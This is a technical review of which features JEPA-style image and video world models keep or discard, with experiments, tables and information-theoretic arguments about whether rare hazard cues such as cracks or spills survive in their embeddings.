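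The other two games are stronger evidence that tuning isn't enough. In one, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus. After tuning, LeWM's error was 0.059 for the clouds and 0.990 for the cactus, so the embedding captured the clouds but not the cactus. The untrained network's error for the cactus was already 0.833, so training had less information about it to discard than in Pong. But the cactus was recoverable in principle, since MotionJEPA reduced the error to 0.011.

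These games are artificial, but other researchers have found a similar problem in models of this type. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) calls it "physical representation laziness" and reports it particularly in highly dynamic environments, even when regularisation has prevented collapse.

### Small marks that take over

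The ball in Pong is both small and fast, so we can't tell from its disappearance which property mattered. A better test is to keep a mark the same size and change only how long it lasts. According to *Predictive Closure*, the Enigma team did this in *The obsessed encoder* (2026) by adding a small pattern to the observations used to train a JEPA. The pattern took over most of the embedding when the team held it fixed within each sequence, but the encoder ignored it when they drew a new one for every observation.

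Sobal and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the distracting background with a second dot that never moved. The probe's accuracy on the moving dot dropped about as much as it had with fixed noise.

Size alone therefore doesn't determine what a JEPA leaves out. A tiny mark can dominate the embedding if it stays still, and the embedding could omit a large object that moves fast enough. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dashcam footage might encode the clouds instead of the behaviour of other traffic.

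Cracks and spills stay where they are, like Sobal and colleagues' fixed noise and unlike a hand moving towards a blade. But the noise was also different in every video, so encoding it helped to spread the embeddings out. Most harm cues lack this advantage. A crack, for example, is absent from most videos. If it appears in one video in a hundred, a feature that is 1 for a cracked blade and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for something present in half of them. In Littwin and colleagues' model, the crack's rarity lowers its covariance and slows its learning, just as a smaller area would.

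Whether a feature counts as slow also depends on how far ahead the model predicts, as *Predictive Closure* points out. Suppose a video runs at 30 frames a second, and the distance between a hand and a blade has a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next. If the correlation falls by the same factor with each frame, it is 0.74 after one second and 0.40 after three. The distance is therefore a slow feature when the model predicts the next frame, but a much faster one when it predicts several seconds ahead.

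### Predictable in time, predictable across a mask

The JEPAs in the dot and Pong experiments predict the next step from the current one. Their encoders receive the whole current frame, so the predictor can use a feature's current value to predict its next value. I-JEPA and V-JEPA instead predict hidden regions from their visible surroundings, so for them a feature is predictable if it can be inferred from those surroundings.

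Littwin and colleagues derive $\lambda$ and $\rho$ for randomly masked views as well as for successive frames. With masked views, the features' final strengths still follow from $\rho$, but $\rho$ measures how well the visible part of a picture predicts the hidden part. A feature can therefore have a high $\rho$ in one kind of training and a low $\rho$ in the other.

A small oil stain on a clean floor, filmed by a fixed camera, stays the same from one frame to the next, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and next-frame training favours it. V-JEPA's masks, however, hide the same region in every frame. When a mask covers the stain, the model can't see it at any point in the clip or infer it from the clean floor around it, so $\rho$ across the mask is close to 0. Fixed backgrounds won because the model could copy them from frame to frame, and the mask prevents that copying.

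Encoding the stain doesn't help the model much when it is visible either. The stain is still constant over time, but the model has to predict other parts of the floor, and a small, isolated stain provides little information about how those look.

Masked training would probably also treat Sobal and colleagues' two kinds of fixed background, photographs and random noise, differently, although both were equally easy to predict from the previous frame. If a mask hid part of a photograph, the rest would help predict what was missing. Visible noise pixels would not help predict hidden ones, so masked training should push the encoder to ignore the noise even when it never changes.

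A fast object may be easier to predict across a mask than from frame to frame. If a hand enters a masked region from the left and half a second later comes out on the right, the visible parts of the clip largely determine its path in between. If the hand stays inside the region for the whole clip, the visible parts contain much less information about it, perhaps only a forearm at the edge.

Under masking, features that extend across the picture, such as the direction of the light or the pattern of the floor tiles, should have the greatest advantage, as slow features do in next-frame prediction. By the same reasoning, a faint watermark repeated over the whole image could take up far more of the embedding than its visibility would suggest, though the dot and Pong experiments did not test masked models.

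A feature's size relative to the mask also matters. A squarish target block in I-JEPA is five or six patches wide, or roughly 90 pixels. A spill wider than that must extend beyond the block, and if the part outside is visible, it helps predict the part inside. A block can completely hide a crack confined to one patch, but a crack of the same width that runs the length of the blade extends past the block, so the visible part may still show where it continues.

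The oil stain might still survive because it can help predict the embeddings of nearby patches. The target encoder processes the whole picture, as it also does in the linear model of *Drive vs. Decay*, so its embedding for a patch of clean floor can contain a trace of a nearby stain. If the stain is visible to the context encoder, encoding it helps predict that trace, and training then rewards the encoder for a detail that the hidden pixels do not contain. The strength of this effect depends on how much the target encoder mixes information between patches, which the equations leave out by treating each feature separately.

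## Is an unpredictable feature dropped even when it matters?

The JEPA loss has no term for how much a feature matters, so importance alone should not protect an unpredictable feature. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) tested this in a small artificial world where one visible feature determines the right action, and could hardly recover that feature from a JEPA's embeddings. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (October 2026) explain the result but argue that it doesn't extend to every unpredictable feature, because some help predict other things.

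### A patch that determines the right action

Pendharkar's world consists of 12-by-12-pixel greyscale images. A 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows a bit, 0 or 1. The background is a wave pattern that moves by a fixed rule, so a model can learn to predict it. At each step the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the bit.

A feature in this world is controllable if the agent's actions change it and exogenous if they don't, and it is relevant if it determines the reward. Pendharkar built a version of the patch for each of the four combinations. The exogenous, relevant version resembles a harm cue. A robot at a workbench did not cause the crack in the blade and does not control its colleague's hand, but it should act differently because of them.

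A separate setting controls the probability that an exogenous bit keeps its value from one step to the next. At 1 the bit never changes, and at 0.5 every new value is a coin flip. The bit determines the right action at every setting, so this "predictability knob" changes how predictable the bit is without changing its relevance. The main experiments use 0.5.

Pendharkar compared six training objectives, all with the same encoder architecture:

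- pixel reconstruction;
- a plain JEPA that predicts the next embedding;
- an action-conditioned JEPA, whose predictor also receives the action;
- a "controllability-based" JEPA, with an extra output that infers the action from consecutive embeddings;
- an inverse-dynamics JEPA, which also learns from the actions and whose result depends on how the agent chose them;
- a reward-grounded JEPA, which also learns from reward labels.

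A seventh model learned directly from the correct value of the bit, as an upper limit. The JEPAs combined the two main guards against collapse, a moving-average target encoder and variance and covariance penalties. Each model produced embeddings of 128 numbers and trained on 20,000 transitions, with three random seeds.

The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the frozen embeddings, where 0.50 is guessing.

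| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse-dynamics JEPA, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
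| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the bit itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain JEPA's embeddings were no better than chance for recovering the exogenous, relevant bit, while reconstruction preserved it perfectly. The inverse-dynamics JEPA also fell to 0.52 on this bit when the agent acted at random.

Image resolution can't explain the failure, because the same encoder architecture kept the bit under reconstruction. Collapse can't explain it either, because the embeddings that lacked the bit had an effective rank of 38 to 42, meaning they varied along about 40 independent directions. The bit was probably not just hard to read, since a small non-linear network that estimated the information about it in the plain JEPA's embeddings found none. Enlarging the embedding from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the probe's accuracy only from 0.510 to 0.558. The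 probes read the encoder's output, not the predictor's, so the encoder had effectively not encoded the bit.

The result held in a second small world, a grid with a drifting texture, where the plain JEPA again scored 0.51 and reconstruction scored 1.00. In a third, with 32-by-32-pixel images, Pendharkar compared the two extremes of predictability. The JEPA scored 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was a coin flip, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across seeds.

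### How far the result reaches

For the objectives that never receive the reward, the relevant and irrelevant columns are almost identical, except for the inverse-dynamics JEPA with informative actions. This follows from the design, because only the reward makes the patch relevant, and without it the two versions pose the same learning problem. The experiment confirms that a purely predictive objective doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, and it measures how completely such an objective can discard a relevant feature.

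The controllable columns are harder to reconcile with Pendharkar's explanation. According to the paper's introduction, every objective keeps a feature that is both controllable and relevant, but the plain and action-conditioned JEPAs scored 0.51 on it. The plain JEPA's failure makes sense, because random actions make the bit change at random. The action-conditioned predictor, however, receives the action that determines the bit's next value, so in principle it can predict the bit perfectly. Unpredictability therefore can't be the only reason these models omit the patch. The background may have filled the embedding first, since it is also perfectly predictable and the loss doesn't favor the patch over another function of the waves. The controllability-based JEPA was also unreliable. Its score of 0.67 averages one seed that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

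The comparison also has no untrained encoder, unlike the Pong experiment, so we can't tell whether training removed the bit or never made the encoder sensitive to it.

This single-author study used three seeds and tiny synthetic images. Pendharkar claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common in natural data or occurs in V-JEPA.

### What a little reward changes

Surprisingly few reward labels were enough to solve the problem. When Pendharkar supplied the reward for 1% of the transitions, the probe's accuracy on the exogenous, relevant bit rose to 0.72. It reached 0.77 with 2% and 1.00 with 5%. The reward-grounded JEPA kept only the two relevant versions of the patch, while reconstruction kept all four.

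We can't use the small number of labels in this experiment to estimate how many a rare harm cue would need. Two per cent of 20,000 transitions is 400 labels, but the bit was 1 about half the time, so those labels included about 200 examples of each value. If a crack appeared in one image in a thousand, 400 randomly chosen images would probably include no cracks, and we would need to label about 200,000 images to collect 200 examples.

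Several methods make these models ignore distractions by separating what the agent can change from what it can't. Rewards are not the usual way to filter out distractions. Separating information by control risks discarding signs of danger that the agent can't influence. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), an earlier method called Denoised MDP sorted information by whether it was controllable and whether it was relevant to reward, and counted it as useful only if it was both. The method therefore tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that affect the reward.

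*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the 192 numbers of LeWM's embedding into 128 for what the robot controls and 64 for everything else, and its planner uses only the 128. This helps with irrelevant distractions. When two coloured rectangles moved along the image's edge, LeWM's success rate on a task with a thin robot arm was 0.07, while CF-JEPA's was 0.48. But if a person reached towards the blade, the hand would belong in the 64 numbers that the planner ignores, so the embedding could contain the hand without affecting the robot's plan. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part, and that it would need to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot.

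*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) reserves part of the embedding for such features. It divides the embedding into four groups by controllability and relevance, and trains the two relevant groups to predict the reward. But its model starts from embeddings trained by reconstruction, so it doesn't have to recover anything that latent prediction dropped.

### Choosing features as a set

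Most theories of what a JEPA keeps consider one feature at a time. Littwin and colleagues look at each feature's regression coefficient, and Sobal and colleagues look at how slowly it changes. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg object that features also help to predict one another. Their example is a cyclist waiting at a traffic light. If the light changes at random, its next colour is unpredictable, but its present colour helps to predict whether the cyclist will ride or stop, so a model that leaves out the light will make worse predictions about the cyclist.

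Their claim uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, $H$, is how uncertain its value is, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two variables, $I$, is how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. For a set of features $S$, let $Y_t(S)$ be the features' values at time $t$. The claim is that an ideally trained encoder represents the set

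$$S^\star \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

A set is feasible if an encoder can represent it and its entropy equals the embedding's capacity. A set's predictive information is the mutual information between its present and next values. The paper calls the feasible set with the most predictive information the predictive closure.

The proof has three steps. First, suppose the guard against collapse forces every encoder's embeddings into the same distribution. All encoders then have the same embedding entropy, $H(P)$, and the same penalty, so only their prediction errors differ.

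Next, suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with the same variance $\sigma$ in each of the embedding's $k$ dimensions. The smallest possible loss is $k\sigma$. If $Z_t$ is the embedding at time $t$,

$$I(Z_t;Z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma) - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on numerical precision. A smaller error always means more mutual information, so the encoder with the lowest loss is also the one whose present embedding contains the most information about the next.

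An embedding and the values of all the features that can be recovered from it determine each other, so the mutual information between successive embeddings equals the predictive information of those features.

The second assumption is strong. Without it, Levy and colleagues show only that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The proof also concerns the best possible encoder, which training may not reach.

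Maximising predictive information is the same as minimising the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\big)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I\big(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\big)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}$$

Here $X_t$ is the whole current image. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the features' next values that remains even when the whole image is known. Predictive leakage is the information about those next values that is in the image but missing from the chosen features. An embedding that includes the cyclist and omits the light has predictive leakage, because the image shows the light and the light helps predict the cyclist. Adding the light removes the leakage but adds aleatoric uncertainty about the light's next colour. Whether the light belongs in the best set of features depends on which effect is larger, and on what else could use the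 same capacity.

### The traffic light and the copied images

To test this, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on collages of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They limited the embedding to three dimensions so that it could not hold every feature of even these simple scenes.

In the first experiment, each frame contains two photographs and a light that is either red or green. At every step, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability $q$ the light determines which one, and otherwise the choice is random. The light's next colour is a coin flip whatever the value of $q$.

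As $q$ rose, a probe recovered the light more accurately from the embedding. A theory based on each feature's own predictability can't explain this result, because that predictability never changed. Stronger regularisation weakened the effect.

With probability $(1+q)/2$, the light correctly indicates which photograph will go. If the embedding identifies both photographs, knowing the light adds $1 - h\big((1+q)/2\big)$ bits about the next frame, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. This is 0.05 bits at $q = 0.25$, 0.19 at $q = 0.5$ (where the light is right three-quarters of the time) and 1 at $q = 1$. The light takes up one bit of capacity in every case.

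The second experiment kept a feature the same and changed the features competing with it. Each collage contained two pairs of photographs, A with B and C with D. Within a pair, a photograph could be copied to the other's position in the next frame, so one position helped predict the other. The average probability of copying was 0.8 for A and B. For C and D, the researchers raised it from 0.75 to 0.95 by changing only how often C was copied to D's position. In all three runs, the embedding switched from representing mainly A and B to mainly C and D, although nothing about A and B had changed.

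A third experiment kept A and B fixed and enlarged the competing group from 2 photographs to 4, 8 and 16, while holding its average copying probability at 0.93. The larger the group, the less accurately the probes recovered its photographs, even though each was as predictable as before. With 16 photographs in the group, the embedding represented A and B better than the group, despite their lower copying probability of 0.85. Representing a group whose members predict one another is useful only if enough of the group fits in the embedding. This reversal was less robust than the switch between pairs, occurring in all three runs at each of the two stronger regulariser settings but in only one of three at the weakest. The size and layout of the photographs also changed with their number.

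The same mechanism can also strengthen a feature indirectly. Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of photograph C from the embedding. With this loss at its highest weight, the probes recovered D almost as accurately as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D. The main results for this experiment come from one seed.

They also gave the predictor the current photograph C as a separate input. For most copying probabilities, this strengthened D in the main embedding, because C helps predict D. It also strengthened A and weakened B, which the theory doesn't explain. In a robot's world model, the action is a similar extra input, so the theory suggests that an action-conditioned JEPA favours features the robot affects and features that help predict those. They did not test this with real actions.

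These experiments are good evidence for the direction of each effect, but they don't show how large it would be in a model such as V-JEPA 2. Levy and colleagues leave that measurement to future work. Their models also differ from I-JEPA and V-JEPA in two ways that matter here. They predict the next frame instead of hidden regions, and they train both encoders' outputs directly, without a stop-gradient.

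In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, Liu (2026) trained small recurrent networks, not JEPAs, on an oscillator driven by a randomly varying outside force. When the loss covered both the oscillator and the force, the networks' internal state mainly tracked the force in 55% of tasks. When the loss covered only the oscillator, this still happened in 24% of tasks, which Liu attributes to the force's usefulness for predicting the oscillator. The paper makes sweeping claims about the limits of predictive learning that these toy systems can't support, but the 24% result is a useful example of a network representing something it didn't have to predict. Liu treats this as a fault, though it would be an advantage if the network were representing a harm cue.

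### Why the two papers agree

Pendharkar's patch was unrelated to the rest of the picture. The background followed its own rule, the bit carried no information about it, and the reward never appeared in the image. Adding the bit to the embedding therefore increased the aleatoric uncertainty and removed no leakage. Levy and colleagues predict that a JEPA will omit such a feature, and they explain Pendharkar's result this way.

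The exceptions in Pendharkar's table also fit, because in both cases the exogenous, relevant bit helped with something the model had to get right. The inverse-dynamics JEPA kept the bit when the agent usually chose the right action, since the bit then helped the model infer the action. The reward-grounded JEPA kept it because the model needed it to account for the reward.

Making the reward visible might not be enough for a JEPA to keep the bit. Suppose a lamp lit up in the next image whenever the action matched. An action-conditioned predictor would need the bit to predict the lamp. Neither paper tests this, but on Levy and colleagues' account the embedding might omit both the bit and the lamp. Together they would take up two bits of capacity and provide one bit of predictive information, while two bits of perfectly predictable background would provide two. A feature that helps predict something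 else may therefore be dropped unless training also favors encoding that other thing.

Pendharkar's title is therefore too broad if read as a claim about all exogenous features that matter for control. The experiment supports the claim only for those that are both unpredictable and uninformative about the rest of what the model encodes.

### What a harm cue would have to foretell

None of these papers studies harm cues, so what follows is an inference from them. The inference also extends a theory about successive frames to masked prediction, where a visible cue has to help predict the hidden part of the clip.

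A spill on a workshop floor may pass this test because people walk around it, fetch a mop or slip. If a mask hides a person and leaves the spill visible, the spill helps to predict the person's path, and encoding people's paths should help a video model make its predictions. A hand close to a blade may also be informative, because the hand or the workpiece will probably move in the next second, and an operator may stop the machine.

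A hairline crack is much less useful for prediction. It matters because the blade may break, but that usually happens long after a clip of a few seconds has ended, if at all. Until then, a cracked saw cuts much like a sound one. The visible part of the crack may help to predict the masked part, but little else.

When workers in training footage notice a hazard, it helps to predict what they do, but a hazard they overlook predicts nothing until the accident. Training on ordinary video would therefore do the least to make a model encode the hazards that people miss, which are the ones where a machine's warning would be most valuable.

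### How much does rarity matter?

Most harm cues are also rare. If one frame in a thousand contains a given cue, the entropy of its presence is

$$H = -0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

Levy and colleagues give a formula for how much a set's predictive information changes when one adds a feature $\phi$:

$$\Delta = I(\phi_t;\,Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t) + I\big((Y_t,\phi_t);\,\phi_{t+1}\mid Y_{t+1}\big)$$

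The first term is the information that the cue's present value adds about the other features' future. The second is the information that the present adds about the cue's own future, beyond what the other features' future provides. Neither term can exceed the cue's entropy, so together they add at most about 0.023 bits of predictive information. This bound is also inferred from the formula, not calculated in the paper.

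Rarity alone does not determine whether the cue is dropped, because the cue also takes very little capacity to represent, at most 0.011 bits compared with one bit for Pendharkar's patch. The outcome depends on how much information the cue adds per bit of capacity, and this ratio can be as high for a rare feature as for a common one.

Suppose that cracks and spills each appear in one frame in a thousand. One crack in a hundred leads to a visible break within the clip, and breaks never happen otherwise. The crack provides about 0.0001 bits about the break, less than a hundredth of the capacity needed to encode the crack. Suppose also that half the people who pass a spill swerve, compared with one in a hundred on a dry floor. The spill provides about 0.0023 bits about swerving, or a fifth of the capacity needed to encode the spill. That is about 23 times as much information as the crack provides,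 though the two cues are equally rare.

In next-frame training, the presence of either cue in one frame also predicts its presence in the next, as with the oil stain filmed by a fixed camera. This brings the second term of the formula close to its maximum. A small, isolated mark loses most of this advantage under V-JEPA's masks.

Training may not discover a rare cue even when keeping it lowers the loss. In Levy and colleagues' proof, adding $\Delta$ bits of information multiplies the smallest possible loss by $2^{-2\Delta/k}$, where $k$ is the number of embedding dimensions. With 192 dimensions, the most the cue can add, 0.023 bits, lowers the loss by only 0.016%. The real benefit is smaller because the cue displaces a little other information.

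The randomness of training can obscure such a small benefit. With batches of 128 images, about 88% would contain no example of a cue that appears once in a thousand images. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse this problem for driving. Suppose that only rare events contribute to the average gradient, and that ordinary and rare examples produce gradients of similar size. The variance of a gradient estimate from all the data is then at least $1/p$ times that of an estimate that uses only the rare events' contributions, where $p$ is the probability of a rare event. For events that occur in one frame in a thousand, this factor is 1,000. Liu and Feng don't study JEPAs, where ordinary frames contribute substantially to the overall gradient, so their argument applies at most to the part of the gradient that would make the encoder more sensitive to the cue.

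The calculation in bits may also understate how much encoding a cue with dramatic consequences reduces the error. It is based on predictions being equally noisy in every situation, and rare accidents are an exception. Squared error depends on how far a prediction misses as well as how often. If a cue present in one frame in a thousand shifts one component of the next embedding by 1, ignoring it adds about 0.001 to the average squared error. If the shift is 5, because the whole scene changes, ignoring it adds about 0.025. A cue that comes before a violent change, such as a blade shattering, is therefore more likely to be worth encoding than its entropy suggests, but only if the training clips show the change.

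## What have trained image and video encoders been found to lose?

Encoders trained on real photographs and video lose local detail, or at least make it hard to extract. The amount varies widely with the training recipe, even among models that predict embeddings. The evidence starts with I-JEPA in 2023, and the most informative comparison is between V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1.

### I-JEPA's pictures and its probes

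Assran, Duval and colleagues generated pictures from I-JEPA's predictions. Object parts keep their pose in these pictures, but the predictor "discards the precise low-level details as well as background information". The pictures reflect the predictor's output averaged over a block of patches, not what the encoder keeps, and the averaging alone could hide a small detail. This version of I-JEPA uses 14-pixel patches, and a block of the usual training size contains 38 to 51 of them, so a detail confined to one patch makes up only 2 or 3% of the averaged vector.

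Linear probes on the encoder's own output gave a more favourable result. On Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects, I-JEPA scored 86.7 for counting the objects and MAE scored 90.5. Both scored 72.4 for depth. DINO, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of an image, scored 86.6 for counting but only 53.4 for depth. DINO's network was smaller than I-JEPA's, which may explain some of the gap, although DINO used finer patches, 8 pixels wide.

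I-JEPA's embeddings retained some low-level information. They matched MAE's on depth and were only about four points worse on counting.

Patch size may matter too. When Assran, Duval and colleagues trained on a larger image collection, the model with 14-pixel patches scored 88.6 on counting and 75.0 on depth. A bigger network with 16-pixel patches was better at recognising places and species but scored only 86.7 and 73.0 on these two tasks. The researchers note that larger patches can harm local prediction tasks. That is plausible, since each patch covers about 31% more area, but the bigger network also trained for only two-thirds as many passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size.

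Replacing I-JEPA's single prediction with a probability distribution also helped. The model in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* beat I-JEPA on both Clevr tasks at both network sizes tested. The paper suggests that a predictor limited to one answer suppresses geometric structure the encoder could otherwise keep. This fits the earlier argument about the latent variable $z$.

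### Why V-JEPA 2's visible patches lost their detail

Mur-Labadia and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on dense tasks, which require an answer for every part of the picture. They froze a 300-million-parameter version and trained a single linear layer on its patch embeddings. It did much worse than one might expect from I-JEPA's Clevr scores.

The first task was to label every pixel in ADE20K, a collection of photographs of varied scenes, with a category such as "wall" or "chair". V-JEPA 2 scored 22.2 out of 100 on the usual measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the area where the predicted and true regions for a category overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all categories. The second task was to estimate depth in NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, and V-JEPA 2 had a root-mean-square error of 0.682 metres. Coloured maps of its embeddings looked noisy, with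 only fragments of local structure.

Mur-Labadia and colleagues trace this to the visible tokens, which receive no loss. V-JEPA 2's predictor returns a vector for every token, but the loss compares only the hidden tokens' vectors with their targets. Suppose one visible token covers a patch of workshop floor. Training optimizes the context encoder for what that token contributes to predictions elsewhere in the clip. Nothing requires the token to describe the floor, so the encoder can use it to store a summary of the whole scene. Some transformers have extra "register" tokens for this purpose, and the researchers suggest that V-JEPA 2's visible tokens act similarly.

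To test the explanation, they added a loss on the visible tokens:

$$L_{\text{dense}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\lVert \hat s_i - s_i\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal C}\lambda_i\,\lVert \hat s_i - s_i\rVert_1, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

$\mathcal M$ is the set of hidden tokens and $\mathcal C$ is the set of visible ones. As before, $\hat s_i$ is the predictor's output and $s_i$ is the target encoder's embedding. The distance $d_i$ is the number of blocks, in space and time, from a visible token to the nearest hidden one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a visible token next to a hidden one has a weight of 0.5, and a visible token four blocks away has a weight of 0.25.

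The weight matters because the predictor can do well on the new task by copying. The context encoder receives the same patch whose embedding the predictor must produce. With a constant weight of 0.05, the ADE20K score rose from 22.2 to 26.4, while accuracy on Something-Something v2, the motion-based action test, fell from 72.8% to 71.0%. A weight of 0.2 gave 29.6 and 62.5%. A weight of 1 gave 24.6 and 51.1%, worse than either smaller weight on both tests. Phasing in a weight of 0.5 during training worked better, giving 32.2 and 61.5%, and adding the distance rule raised these to 33.8 and 62.5%.

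This still left action recognition about ten points below where it had started. The second change, which the researchers call deep self-supervision, recovered nearly all of that drop. A small network merges the outputs of three intermediate encoder layers and the last one, and passes the result to the predictor. The predictor predicts each of the four layers separately, and both parts of the loss apply to all four.

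The table gives the effect of each change, added one after another. For depth, lower is better.

| Training recipe | ADE20K, mIoU | NYUv2 depth error, m | Something-Something v2, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million parameters | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| + loss on visible tokens | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| + loss on intermediate layers | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
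| + more varied training data | 40.8 | 0.418 | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| + separate input layers for images and video | 41.4 | 0.415 | 72.6 | 81.6 |
| + 2 billion parameters | 47.1 | 0.365 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| + final phase with larger images and longer clips | 47.9 | 0.307 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The two changes to the loss account for 16.4 of the 25.7 points gained on ADE20K and 58% of the reduction in depth error. These shares would probably differ if the researchers had added the changes in another order, but the first and third rows use the same data and encoder size, and all the targets are still embeddings. Much of V-JEPA 2's weakness in local detail therefore came from where its designers applied the loss, rather than from latent prediction itself.

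### Equal sizes, and what the scores measure

The paper's main comparison is between a V-JEPA 2 with one billion parameters and a V-JEPA 2.1 with two billion. Its fuller results add a one-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv3, a much larger image model descended from DINO. Cityscapes and VOC12 are two more labelling tests, and KITTI tests depth estimation in street scenes.

| Encoder | Parameters | ADE20K | Cityscapes | VOC12 | NYUv2 error | KITTI error |
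|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 24.4 | 45.9 | 63.9 | 0.642 | 4.650 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 billion | 47.8 | 71.8 | 84.7 | 0.350 | 2.601 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 47.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 0.307 | 2.461 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 0.309 | 2.346 |

Model size explains little of the improvement. With one billion parameters, V-JEPA 2.1 achieves nearly all of the gain on ADE20K and 87% of the gain on NYUv2. The resolution of the training video also explains little. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues kept the resolution at 256 pixels in the final training phase instead of raising it to 384, the one-billion-parameter model still scored 47.8 on ADE20K, and its NYUv2 error was 0.359 instead of 0.350.

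V-JEPA 2.1 matches DINOv3 on indoor depth but trails it by eight points on ADE20K and almost as many on Cityscapes. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspect that their training data contains too few cluttered scenes, but they don't test this. Such a gap would matter in scenes like a workshop bench.

The better embeddings seem to help robots as well, although the evidence is thin. With a controller built on V-JEPA 2, a robot arm grasped a cup in 60% of trials. Replacing the encoder with V-JEPA 2.1 raised this to 70%, and planning further ahead raised it to 80%. Each figure is an average over ten tasks, so the rise from 60% to 70% is one more success. V-JEPA 2.1 is also better than V-JEPA 2 at anticipating when a hand will touch an object.

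All of these scores are largely insensitive to very small details. If a model with a depth error of 0.307 metres became wrong by a full metre over one thousandth of each image, its overall error would rise only to about 0.308. The labelling scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on getting the outlines of objects right and have no category for a crack. Mur-Labadia and colleagues show selected examples in which V-JEPA 2.1 follows the contour of a traffic light, but these don't show how often it captures thin structures.

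The loss on visible tokens should still make a crack more likely to survive in the representation. In the linear model of Littwin and colleagues, a feature's final strength depends on how well one view predicts it in the other. Under V-JEPA 2's loss, an isolated crack does poorly by this measure because it reveals little about hidden patches. For a visible token in V-JEPA 2.1, both encoders receive the same cracked patch, so the crack is almost perfectly predictable. Neither paper draws this inference, which holds only if the target encoder responds to the crack. If it doesn't, the target contains no trace of the crack, and the new loss doesn't train the context encoder to start representing it.

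### Detail that fades towards the last layer

Most users of a vision transformer take only the output of its last layer, but earlier layers still hold some of the detail missing there. Mur-Labadia and colleagues showed this with two models of 300 million parameters, one trained with the loss on intermediate layers and one without. For the model without it, giving the linear probe four layers instead of just the last raised the ADE20K score from 34.9 to 39.1 and lowered the depth error from 0.513 to 0.463. For the model with it, the same change raised the score only from 42.0 to 43.9 and lowered the error only from 0.381 to 0.370. A probe that reads four layers has more inputs, which could help in both cases. The smaller benefit for the second model suggests that its last layer already contained much of the detail missing from the first model's last layer.

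I-JEPA, an image model, also gets worse at distinguishing nearby positions in its later layers. *CascadeJEPA* measures this across layers by matching points between two views of the same object. In early layers, I-JEPA did about as well as MAE and iBOT, a relative of DINO. Its accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and then dropped sharply, while MAE's improved with depth and iBOT's stayed fairly stable.

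As I-JEPA's training increased from 100 to 600 passes through the data, its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose steadily, but its matching score fell by 27.0% and its depth score by 14.2%. When its embeddings were restricted to a few directions, 16 directions were enough to retain 98% of the depth score after 100 passes, and four were enough after 600. The paper suggests that the encoder was compressing geometry into a coarser form. This gradual decline would be expected if features that don't help with prediction fade during training, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the cause.

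CascadeJEPA loses less than I-JEPA while still predicting embeddings. It links two I-JEPA stages so that the second can draw on the first, and the first hides two large blocks instead of four smaller ones. The first stage's encoder also processes the full grid of patches, with hidden patches replaced by zeros instead of removed. On ScanNet, which contains indoor scenes, the share of points matched to within 5 pixels rose from 1.52% for I-JEPA to 26.11%. On NAVI, which contains views of single objects, it rose from 1.59% to 4.26%.

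The decline in I-JEPA's geometry during training is too small to explain why CascadeJEPA outperformed it. CascadeJEPA trained for only half as long as the I-JEPA model, which could be an advantage, but reversing a fall of 27% would raise I-JEPA's NAVI score only to about 2.2%.

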